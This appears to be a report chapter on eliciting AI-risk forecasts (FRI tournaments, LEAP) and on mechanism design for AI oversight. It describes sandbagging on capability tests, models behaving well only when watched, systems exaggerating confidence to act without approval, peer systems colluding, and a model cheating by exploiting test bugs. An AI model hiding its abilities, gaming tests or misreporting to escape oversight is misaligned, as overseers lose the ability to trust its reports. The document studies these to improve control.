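In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Two groups competed for $100 prizes, one under the Brier rule and the other under reciprocal scoring, while a control group had a chance of winning $100 regardless of accuracy. On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median forecaster scored −0.53 under the Brier rule, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which covered the forecasters' whole range of uncertainty, the Brier group did slightly better, with −0.61 against −0.51 for the reciprocal scoring group.

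The study shows that people can forecast about as well when they predict a panel's opinion as when they predict the outcome, but this panel's opinions were unusually closely tied to the outcomes. Its 17 members were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in past forecasting tournaments, and were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes. On the extinction question, each group would be predicting the opinions of people whose forecasts can't be scored against the outcome either.

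In the second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various US policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasters converged and that their recommendations hold up in hindsight. This study is closer to the intended use, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt. For the same reason, hindsight is a less exact check than the outcomes in the first study.

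Neither study removes the objection that reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for reporting the opinion they expect from the other group instead of their own. An organiser can avoid this by asking each person for two numbers, their own belief and their prediction of the others' forecasts, and scoring only the prediction. Forecasters then have no reason to misreport their own belief, but they earn nothing directly for the effort they put into forming it.

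### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, wrote rationales, and then revised both in discussion with teams of other forecasters. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. They also awarded prizes for rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

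The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Few participants changed their minds, even among those most active in the discussions. People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to give high ratings to the risks from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement had little to do with AI.

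Despite this gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks. Superforecasters raised their forecast of extinction caused by AI more than fourfold when told to assume that AI reached roughly human-level abilities by 2070, so some of their optimism came from doubting that it would.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Good judges of opinion may also be good judges of risk, but the same result could occur if everyone assumes that others think as they do. If the group's median is 1%, a person who believes 1% will then predict it perfectly, and one who believes 20% will be far off. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second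 explanation, as it reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. The participants with high reciprocal accuracy may therefore have been those with typical views, and a principal who gave them more weight would partly be counting the majority twice.

The percentages may also be sensitive to how the questions were presented. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when FRI asked one way, and 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and gave low-probability examples. Participants in the tournament were probably less easily swayed, since many of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. Still, one reader pointed out that the briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Such a list has the same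 effect as the published figure in the example above, whether or not there is a prize for agreement.

### The short-run questions that have resolved

The tournament also included short-run questions, which can be scored against the outcome in the ordinary way. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

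| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results surprised the experts less than it surprised the other group. A principal who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts, but how strongly depends on whether the results are independent. If they were, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than expected, they are worth little more than a single result, and each result alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

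Domain experts were too optimistic about green technology, however. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters forecast $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. One explanation is that the experts expected faster change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

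Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but their individual members didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's forecasts, but it didn't beat the formula that extended the trend either.

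The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants who did well on these questions held different views about 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. A principal therefore can't use the short-run record to choose between 3% and 0.38%, even though that record favours the experts on AI. Predicting exam scores accurately doesn't guarantee accuracy about whether a much more capable system would try to harm people, or succeed.

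### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought 22 people together to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design a test of their dispute. According to FRI's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts concerned about AI. They were referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement that has given much attention to catastrophic risks.

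Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, held online discussions and video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit their changes to arguments made during the project.

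FRI asked both sides to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' answers implied that resolving one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap between the two sides by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

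A good crux is hard to find because the two sides must predict its answer differently, and the answer must matter to at least one of them. People who disagree about 2100 may expect much the same of the next few years. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. Finding them would raise her estimate to 26%, and not finding them would lower it to 14%. These average to 20%, as they must, because if she expected her estimate to fall, she should already have lowered it. A sceptic who sees only a 10% chance that evaluators will find the abilities expects her estimate to average 0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 14 = 15.2%. If both saw the same chance, neither would expect her estimate to change on average.

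The most informative questions also differed between the two sides. The concerned group gave the highest rank to questions about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and about real systems showing harmful, power-seeking behaviour. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said they would revise their views if a demonstration confirmed one.

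Much of the dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform people in most economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A government that asks only about extinction by 2100 would miss how much the two groups agree about the longer future.

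### A panel that reports every month

In June 2025 FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a much broader group about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy completed at least one of the first three surveys. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

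FRI pays experts $2,000 a year, and superforecasters $1,000, if they complete every survey. It also gives prizes for accuracy and separate prizes for good written reasoning. To measure accuracy, it uses the Brier rule for yes-or-no events. For quantities such as electricity use, forecasters give several percentiles, and they lose different amounts for being too high and too low. At the 25th percentile, they lose 0.75 points for each unit too high and 0.25 for each unit too low. Raising the forecast by one unit therefore adds 0.75 to the loss if the outcome lies below the forecast and subtracts 0.25 if it lies above. The two balance when the outcome has a 25% chance of lying below the forecast, so an honest 25th percentile has the lowest expected loss.

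Murphy and colleagues note that this may fail if payments don't rise linearly with accuracy, since large prizes for the top few can reward extreme forecasts. For questions without an outcome, they are considering reciprocal scoring and choice matching. Choice matching, which is related to the Bayesian truth serum, bases part of each person's score on how well others who gave the same answer predicted the rest of the group's answers. None of the first three surveys used either method.

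Some LEAP questions already ask experts to predict the panel's opinions. One asks what share of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" AI progress best matches what has happened. The average expert answered 23%. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), FRI first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and changed the wording after readers objected. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will call the progress rapid gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The answer alone therefore doesn't give the expert's own probability of rapid progress.

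*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This means a system that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Since the first survey, both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, and the superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much as the experts.

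In the same survey, participants forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length is the time a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the median forecasts for the end of the year.

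That is only one forecast, and forecasters aren't always too cautious about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different survey, in which the median forecast for a set of very hard maths problems was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on a test of cyber skills by 20 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth LEAP survey, in which FRI returned to the question that had divided XPT participants. FRI asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. It also asked about smaller disasters and about when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The questions about smaller events may resolve soon enough for FRI to score the forecasts.

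### Why the forecasters still disagree

Some XPT participants blamed the format. One said that a single early forecast took about 90 minutes and that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. The same person thought other people's notes were hasty and said their team was a list of mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to examine assumptions on calls, because comment threads had never changed their mind on anything so complicated. Participants also complained that they had to spread their effort over 59 topics and that some answers were careless, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

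These complaints probably explain some of the failure to learn from each other, but not most of the gap. The adversarial collaboration had video calls, a single topic and far fewer people, but the gap remained. FRI found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, so the sceptics may have understood the other side less completely than it seemed.

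Participant selection has more effect on how large the gap looks. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. According to a commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas. The adversarial collaboration chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is not evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

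LEAP gives some idea of what a broader sample would show. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, and the results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues reduced their weight to match their share of the invitations. The panel's experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed with each other. But its first three surveys were about AI's abilities, adoption and social effects, and even the two sides of the adversarial collaboration agreed about some of those. Selection also can't explain why tournament participants didn't change their forecasts after hearing the other side.

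Karger and colleagues offer an explanation based on incentives. Careful reasoners who shared their evidence should have moved closer to agreement. People looking to confirm their existing beliefs would not, and they would have more freedom to do so when they will never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. Consistent with this explanation, strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This pattern would also fit someone who sincerely expects a few ordinary years followed by a disaster. Sceptics may have had biases of their own, such as a habit of predicting that little will change, which works well on the short-range questions where superforecasters earned their records.

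Differing priors seem to account for much of the remaining disagreement. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The same evidence would move someone who started at 20% to 98%, so the two would still disagree.

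A better scoring rule could encourage effort and reduce careless answers. Squared penalties are very small for errors about events this unlikely. At $1,000 per point, a forecaster who predicts 3% loses only 69 cents if the other group's median is 0.38%. Under a logarithmic penalty that treats the median as the true probability, the forecaster would lose about $19. This would give forecasters more reason to think about small probabilities and to learn why the other group believes what it does. But on the extinction question, it would still pay them for knowing the other group's opinion.

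Paying forecasters to persuade each other has the same difficulty. An organiser can reward a rationale for improving other people's forecasts about 2025, but can judge whether it improved a forecast about 2100 only by comparing that forecast with other forecasts. Payments also have no predictable effect on who accepts the invitation, and an organiser can't use them to find out which prior is right.

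Cruxes partly solve this problem, because a principal can score forecasts on the questions that lead up to the disputed one. In the example, the principal can use a proper scoring rule to pay the concerned forecaster for their probability that evaluators will find dangerous abilities by 2030. The forecaster can also state in advance that they would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 14% if evaluators find none. In that case, the principal can check in 2030 whether the forecaster makes that revision, but it still can't check whether 14% is right.

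## Asking an AI system or its developer what the system can do

The forecasters in these tournaments judged AI from outside. An AI system and the company that built it may both know more about the system's abilities than any outsider does. Both have a stake in the answer, because a principal may restrict a system that turns out to be dangerous.

A system reports on itself mainly through its test scores. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) use "report" to mean anything a system does before deployment that affects how the principal treats it, including interviews and behaviour during a trial period. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

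A system doesn't need a plan to behave this way. If developers retrain every system they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, the ones they keep may include some that behave well only when someone is watching. The theory therefore requires only that an AI system's choices be consistent enough to describe as if it wanted something, whether or not it really does.

### Systems can hide ability but not fake it

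A high score on a test of breaking into networks proves that a system can do it, but a low score may mean that the system can't or that it chose not to. The two OpenAI models that solved AISI's Zero Energy network therefore proved that they could break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what it can do, although nothing suggests that it held back.

This asymmetry has exceptions. For example, a system that had memorised a test's answers could look stronger than it is. It also applies only to ability, since any system can claim good intentions.

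In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, a system's type consists of the actions it can take, what it wants, what it believes about the situation, and how much more it will learn before it acts. A mechanism is a rule that the principal commits to in advance. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. The system reports a type. It can claim to be less capable than it is, but not more.
2. The principal recommends a plan and sets a reward for each action, which may depend on the report. An infinitely negative reward amounts to a ban.
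3. The system learns more about the situation and acts.

Under their revelation principle, if a principal can reach an outcome in equilibrium with some combination of tests, interviews and rules, it can also reach that outcome with a three-step rule under which the system does best by reporting honestly and following the plan. The principal can therefore limit its search to such rules. The principle doesn't guarantee that any of them is good, or that systems are honest under the rules now in use.

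Suppose a system is either strong or weak. It receives permissions worth 10 to it if the principal thinks it is weak, and permissions worth 4 if the principal knows it is strong. A strong system therefore loses 6 by revealing itself, and will do so only if the principal adds a reward of at least 6. A weak system can't claim this reward because it can't pass the test for strong systems, so the principal can offer any larger reward without attracting false claims. If weak systems could pose as strong ones, any reward above 6 would give them an incentive to do so.

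The principal has to value the permissions by what a strong system could do with them, because a strong system might claim to be weak and then use its permissions for something no weak system could do. If that use makes the permissions worth 15 to a strong system, the reward has to be at least 11.

### When permissions are the only reward

If the principal can't offer a separate reward, strong systems have a reason to hide their ability unless they get at least as much freedom as weak ones. Whether the principal wants to give them that much freedom depends on how a system's ability relates to its bias, meaning how far its aims differ from the principal's.

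Bergemann and colleagues study this with a simple decision. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the system knows this number. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the system's action and the right one. A system with bias *b* prefers an action *b* higher than the right one, so the principal caps its actions. A system's ability is the highest action it can take.

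If the principal knows the bias, the best cap is 1 − *b*. That cap binds when the right action is above 1 − 2*b*, and the average right action is then 1 − *b*. If the system can't reach the cap, no cap is needed.

Suppose a weak system can take actions up to 0.8 and a strong one up to 1.

- *The strong system is less biased.* The weak system has a bias of 0.4 and the strong one 0.1, so the best caps are 0.6 and 0.9. The strong system gets more freedom by showing its ability, and the weak one can't imitate it. The principal does as well as if it had known everything from the start.
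- *The strong system is more biased.* The biases are now 0.1 and 0.4, so the principal would like to leave the weak system free to go up to 0.8 and hold the strong one to 0.6. But the strong system can pretend to be weak and get 0.8.

In the second case, the principal's best option is to set one cap for everybody, so it gains nothing by asking. The table shows the principal's average loss if the two types are equally likely.

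| Rule when the strong system is more biased | Highest action, weak system | Highest action, strong system | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal knows the type | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.042 |
| One cap for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| Separate caps, and the strong system hides | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.049 |
| Principal always chooses 0.5 without the system | – | – | 0.083 |

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for any number of ability levels. Testing serves the principal as well as full knowledge would if bias never rises with ability, and it is useless if bias never falls with ability. If systems of medium ability are the most biased, the principal should give a range of systems the same cap and allow more only to those that prove they are stronger.

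The favourable result assumes that the principal knows how bias changes with ability, which is a disputed question about AI. A principal who wrongly expects strong systems to be less biased would allow the strong system in the second case to go up to 0.9. The principal's average loss from that system would be 0.102, which is worse than not using it.

The futility result also depends on permissions being the only reward. In the second case, the strong system gains about 0.099 by hiding, measured in squared distance from its preferred action. A separate reward of that size for passing the test would make it reveal itself, as the reward of 6 did in the simpler example.

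Asking a system about its aims is harder because a system can give any answer, whatever its aims are. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, if systems have equal ability and their biases aren't too large, a single cap does at least as well as any permissions that depend on the answers. The cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. If the principal knows that the bias is 0.2, the cap is 0.8. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, the cap falls to 0.72. An unbiased system then loses freedom because it can't prove that it is unbiased.

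### Using one system to discipline another

Peer prediction can provide the missing reward. Bergemann and colleagues treat each system's report about itself as a forecast of what the other will report. To adapt one of their examples to ability, suppose two systems are both strong with probability ½, and each is the only strong one with probability ¼. A strong system then assigns probability ⅔ to the other being strong, while a weak system assigns probability 1. The principal therefore treats a report of "strong" as a forecast of ⅔ and a report of "weak" as a forecast of 1, and scores each with a version of the Brier rule.

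If the other system is honest, a strong system expects a score of 5/9 for saying "strong" and 1/3 for saying "weak". The difference is 2/9, so the principal must multiply the scores by at least 27 to outweigh a gain of 6 from hiding. If the two types' beliefs were 50% and 51%, the multiplier would have to be at least 30,000. If their beliefs were the same, no multiplier would work.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the principal can get the systems to follow any plan they can carry out, provided the rewards are large enough and the beliefs are distinct. The systems don't need a common prior, but the principal has to know what each type would believe about the others. The principal also has to know what each type wants, because the reward also cancels the system's own interest in the action.

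The theorem makes honesty an equilibrium but doesn't rule out other equilibria, and Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work. In the adapted example, it helps that weak systems can't say "strong", because a strong system then does best by saying it whatever the other system does. If the reports were about something both types could fake, there would be another equilibrium in which one system always said "strong" and the other always said "weak".

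Coupled rewards, which depend on both systems' actions, use competition instead. Suppose two systems know the right number and have equal and opposite biases, but the principal doesn't know how large the biases are. The principal can fine each system 4.5 times the squared distance between their answers. If the biases are 0.3 and −0.3, this fine moves the answers from 0.3 on either side of the truth to 0.03. A larger fine brings them even closer to the truth. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these answers are the only equilibrium. They also design rewards for opposite biases of different sizes, which work if the principal knows how one bias depends on the other.

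The fine does nothing if both systems have a bias of 0.3, because their answers already match. It also relies on the systems knowing the truth and therefore never honestly disagreeing. Suppose instead that two unbiased systems honestly estimate a risk at 20% and 40%, and each knows the other's estimate. The same fine makes them report 29% and 31%, so the principal misses most of the disagreement it wanted to know about.

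In the last example, a weak system monitors a strong one. The monitor can't tell what the right action is, but it can see the actor's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor is biased too. The principal can let it approve or reject the actor, choose the actor's permissions, or set the actor's rewards. More power lets the monitor correct the actor more precisely, but towards what the monitor prefers. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the actor's is either 0 or 0.3. If the chance that the actor is biased is below 9%, the principal should only let the monitor approve or reject. Between 9% and 12%, it should let the monitor choose permissions, and above 12%, set rewards.

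In theory, a principal who knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias can still get the ideal outcome. The principal offers the monitor a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the actor might have. The monitor picks the right schedule because, under a wrong one, the actor will sometimes take an extreme action that the monitor strongly dislikes. But the monitor can also pick a wrong schedule by honest mistake. If it underestimates the actor's bias by 0.05, the actor takes the extreme action in 5% of cases, which would be an unacceptable risk with a system that can attack computer networks.

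### Whether training supplies these rewards

Software that trains an AI system can multiply a reward by 30,000 at no cost, and Bergemann and colleagues rely on this. But a larger number isn't necessarily a larger incentive. Their model adds a reward to fixed preferences, whereas training changes the preferences by making rewarded behaviour more likely. Training also can't reward a strong system for an ability it never shows. Once training is over, scores may not affect the system's behaviour, and the principal may have only permissions to offer.

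Training doesn't reliably give models suitable beliefs either. Two copies of one model are both strong or both weak, so a strong copy's belief about the other differs as much as possible from a weak copy's. But the peer score then rewards them for giving matching reports. Like the auditors who always say "above", they can both say "weak", earn the full score and keep the permissions. Models from different companies would find this harder to coordinate, but one model's ability may be such weak evidence of the other's that the multiplier becomes enormous.

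Coupled rewards require the developer to know how the systems' biases are related. Training one system to overstate risks and another to understate them might produce opposite biases, but the developer would still need evidence that the biases have the relationship the rewards depend on.

### Honest answers that nobody can check

A developer could instead train a system to answer questions about its abilities, starting with questions whose answers the developer can check. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies here too, because the system may learn to predict what the developer's tests would show instead of reporting what it can do. A system that has learned this will answer "no" when the tests underestimate its ability, and its low score will seem to confirm the answer.

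The problem is limited to cases where a system says it can't do something, because no demonstration can confirm that. If the system says it can, the developer can ask for a demonstration.

The theorem rests on several premises, and some are more realistic than others.

- *The evaluator would make a mistake somewhere outside training.* This is hard to deny for any test of a system that knows more than its testers.
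- *Training does not favour any one of several equally capable systems.* Real training methods do have tendencies, for example towards systems that are easier to learn. These might favour honesty, but they might equally favour predicting the tests.
- *The system responds optimally to every change in its circumstances.* No real system does, so a real one may follow some mixture of the two policies.
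- *The system and the developer describe the world in the same terms.* This makes the developer's task easier than it really is, so dropping the assumption would not rescue the training method.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. In that case, rewarding true answers during training also rewards honesty. Developers could study how often this honesty carries over to questions nobody can check. To do so, they could train systems with hidden abilities they already know about, then ask the systems about those abilities.

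### When a forecast decides the system's autonomy

A developer may ask a system to state its probability of success before each task and let it proceed without approval if that probability is high enough. The developer can check these forecasts against the results, so a proper scoring rule would keep the system honest if the score were its only incentive, as Lovén (2026) confirms in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, but permission to proceed without approval may also be an incentive.

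Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove that a system can't always do all three of these things together: choose the most useful action, state that action's true probability of success, and act without approval. The proof assumes only that, on some tasks, the most useful action's probability of success is below the threshold for acting without approval. On those tasks, a system that chooses the most useful action and reports its probability honestly must ask for approval. A system can avoid asking by exaggerating the probability, or by choosing a less useful action that it is more confident about.

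Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the system's actual estimate is 0.7. Under the Brier rule, reporting 0.8 raises its expected penalty by 0.01, so the system will exaggerate if it gains more than that from acting alone. The same problem arises when an expert with an outside interest reports a risk just below a regulator's limit.

Exaggeration doesn't always lead to bad decisions. If the principal knows that acting alone is worth 0.01 to the system on every task, it can raise the threshold to 0.9. A system whose actual estimate is at least 0.8 will then state 0.9 or more, while one with a lower estimate would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain by acting alone. The principal approves exactly the tasks it wanted to, although some of the stated probabilities are false. Lovén and colleagues prove that such a sharp threshold is the best rule when the stakes are the same for every task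 and small enough. If acting alone is worth more than 0.04 in this example, even a threshold of 1 lets through some tasks that the principal would reject.

Checking whether a system's forecasts are accurate on average can miss misreporting. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and a 75% chance on the rest. If it always says 85%, its forecasts match its overall success rate, but every task passes the 80% threshold, including the half that should have failed it. Detecting plain exaggeration takes many results. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 tasks are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at most a 5% chance of a miss.

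The conflict arises only if the system gains from acting alone. That is likely if training rewards it for completing tasks but not for referring them to a person. A developer could reward referrals equally, but the system might then refer everything. Lovén and colleagues report that an experiment with 540 configurations confirmed their hypotheses and that the results held for two more model families. In these experiments, software picked the best-scoring of several answers, so they are evidence about selection, not about what a system learns in training.

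Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. In the first, the principal enforces a commitment to honest reports and has a trusted person or system do the tasks that fall below the threshold. This assumes that the principal can block dishonest reports, which was the original problem. In the second, a separate critic states the probability and earns only the accuracy score. The critic must know as much about the task as the system that performs it, and it must not share that system's interest in autonomy. It also needs training on tasks with known results, so the problem of unchecked answers remains for tasks whose success nobody can judge.

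### Developers with something to lose

A developer faces much the same choice as the strong system. The 2024 and 2025 safety frameworks that Bergemann and colleagues quote from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tie a model's release to its tested abilities, with more safeguards or review for dangerous ones. If an immediate release is worth 10 to a developer and a delayed one is worth 4, the developer loses 6 by reporting danger. It can avoid this loss without lying by testing less thoroughly and truthfully reporting a low score.

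A principal can't simply offer the missing 6. The payment is now real money, and anything above 6 would make a dangerous model more profitable than a safe one. The developer could then profit by building the dangerous ability, even though it couldn't fake it. A penalty for concealment avoids this problem. If an outsider has a 20% chance of discovering a concealed danger, the penalty has to be at least 30. The principal could also impose the same delay on every model, as with the single cap, but developers of safe models would then lose 6 too.

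Some developers may not need to be paid to report dangerous capabilities. Customers and investors value capable models, so proof of ability can benefit a developer even when it brings restrictions. OpenAI, for example, announced that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold. This shows that a developer will sometimes report danger despite the likely restrictions, but not how often others stay silent.

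As in Krishna and Morgan's model, a principal may learn little more from asking both the system and its developer than from asking only one, since both may gain from a low score. An outside evaluator who earns a bounty for finding dangerous abilities has the opposite bias, and so a reason to exaggerate. But if the principal pays only for a demonstration, the evaluator can't collect for an ability the system doesn't have.

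## Obstacles to using these mechanisms for a release decision

Suppose a regulator will let a company release a new model only if the model is below a danger threshold for cyberattacks. It asks four experts for advice: two human evaluators from different organisations and two AI systems from different developers, neither of which built the model. A judge on the regulator's staff reads their reports and gives a verdict. The regulator breaks the threshold down into 20 claims, such as "the model can break into test system 7 without human help", and each expert gives a probability for every claim.

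### Writing the claims

Experts can agree on every fact in a test log and still disagree about the result. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and the estimate depends on how METR counts those attempts.

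| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count them as failures, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. If the regulator asked whether the model's time horizon was above 48 hours, one honest expert could say "almost certainly not" and another "almost certainly", and neither a better payment rule nor more evidence would bring their answers closer.

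The standard method may also be the wrong one for a cyber threshold. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions included exploits that revealed a hidden set of tests. These submissions fail the assigned task, but they also demonstrate, on a small scale, the ability the regulator is worried about. The regulator can write two claims, one about solving the task within the rules and one about getting the answer by any means. Before the panel starts, it can have two people separately apply the wording to old test logs, then rewrite any claim on which their results differ.

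Experts should also have to assess all 20 claims, because otherwise they may skip the uncertain ones, on which the regulator most needs advice. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters can lower their average Brier loss by skipping questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.16 can lower it further by skipping every claim with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because even a perfectly accurate forecast would have an expected loss above 0.16.

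### Finding independent experts

Few people can judge whether a model is dangerous, and developers keep turning to the same organisations. METR has six people working inside Anthropic and is also one of four outside assessors at OpenAI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

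The companies also choose their own evaluators, and experts in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describe this as a threat to independence. An evaluator can have more at stake than its next contract. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but no fee for accurate forecasts could match an offer of that size.

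Rules about conflicts of interest help. California's new law on AI auditors bars them from reviewing their own earlier work and from assigning anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the past 12 months (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). But the field is so small that strict rules may exclude most of the people who understand the models. The regulator could widen the pool by recruiting people who test the security of banks or power grids. They know what a hardened system is, even if they have to learn how to test an AI model.

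The two AI systems may also have conflicts of interest. Their developers compete with the company under review and might gain from a delay, and nobody knows whether a model trained by a competitor would favour that competitor. The regulator should run both systems on its own computers so that neither developer can read the company's logs or influence the answers. Because a fee doesn't change how an AI system answers after training, the regulator also has to choose the systems by their record on settled claims.

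### Giving the experts the evidence

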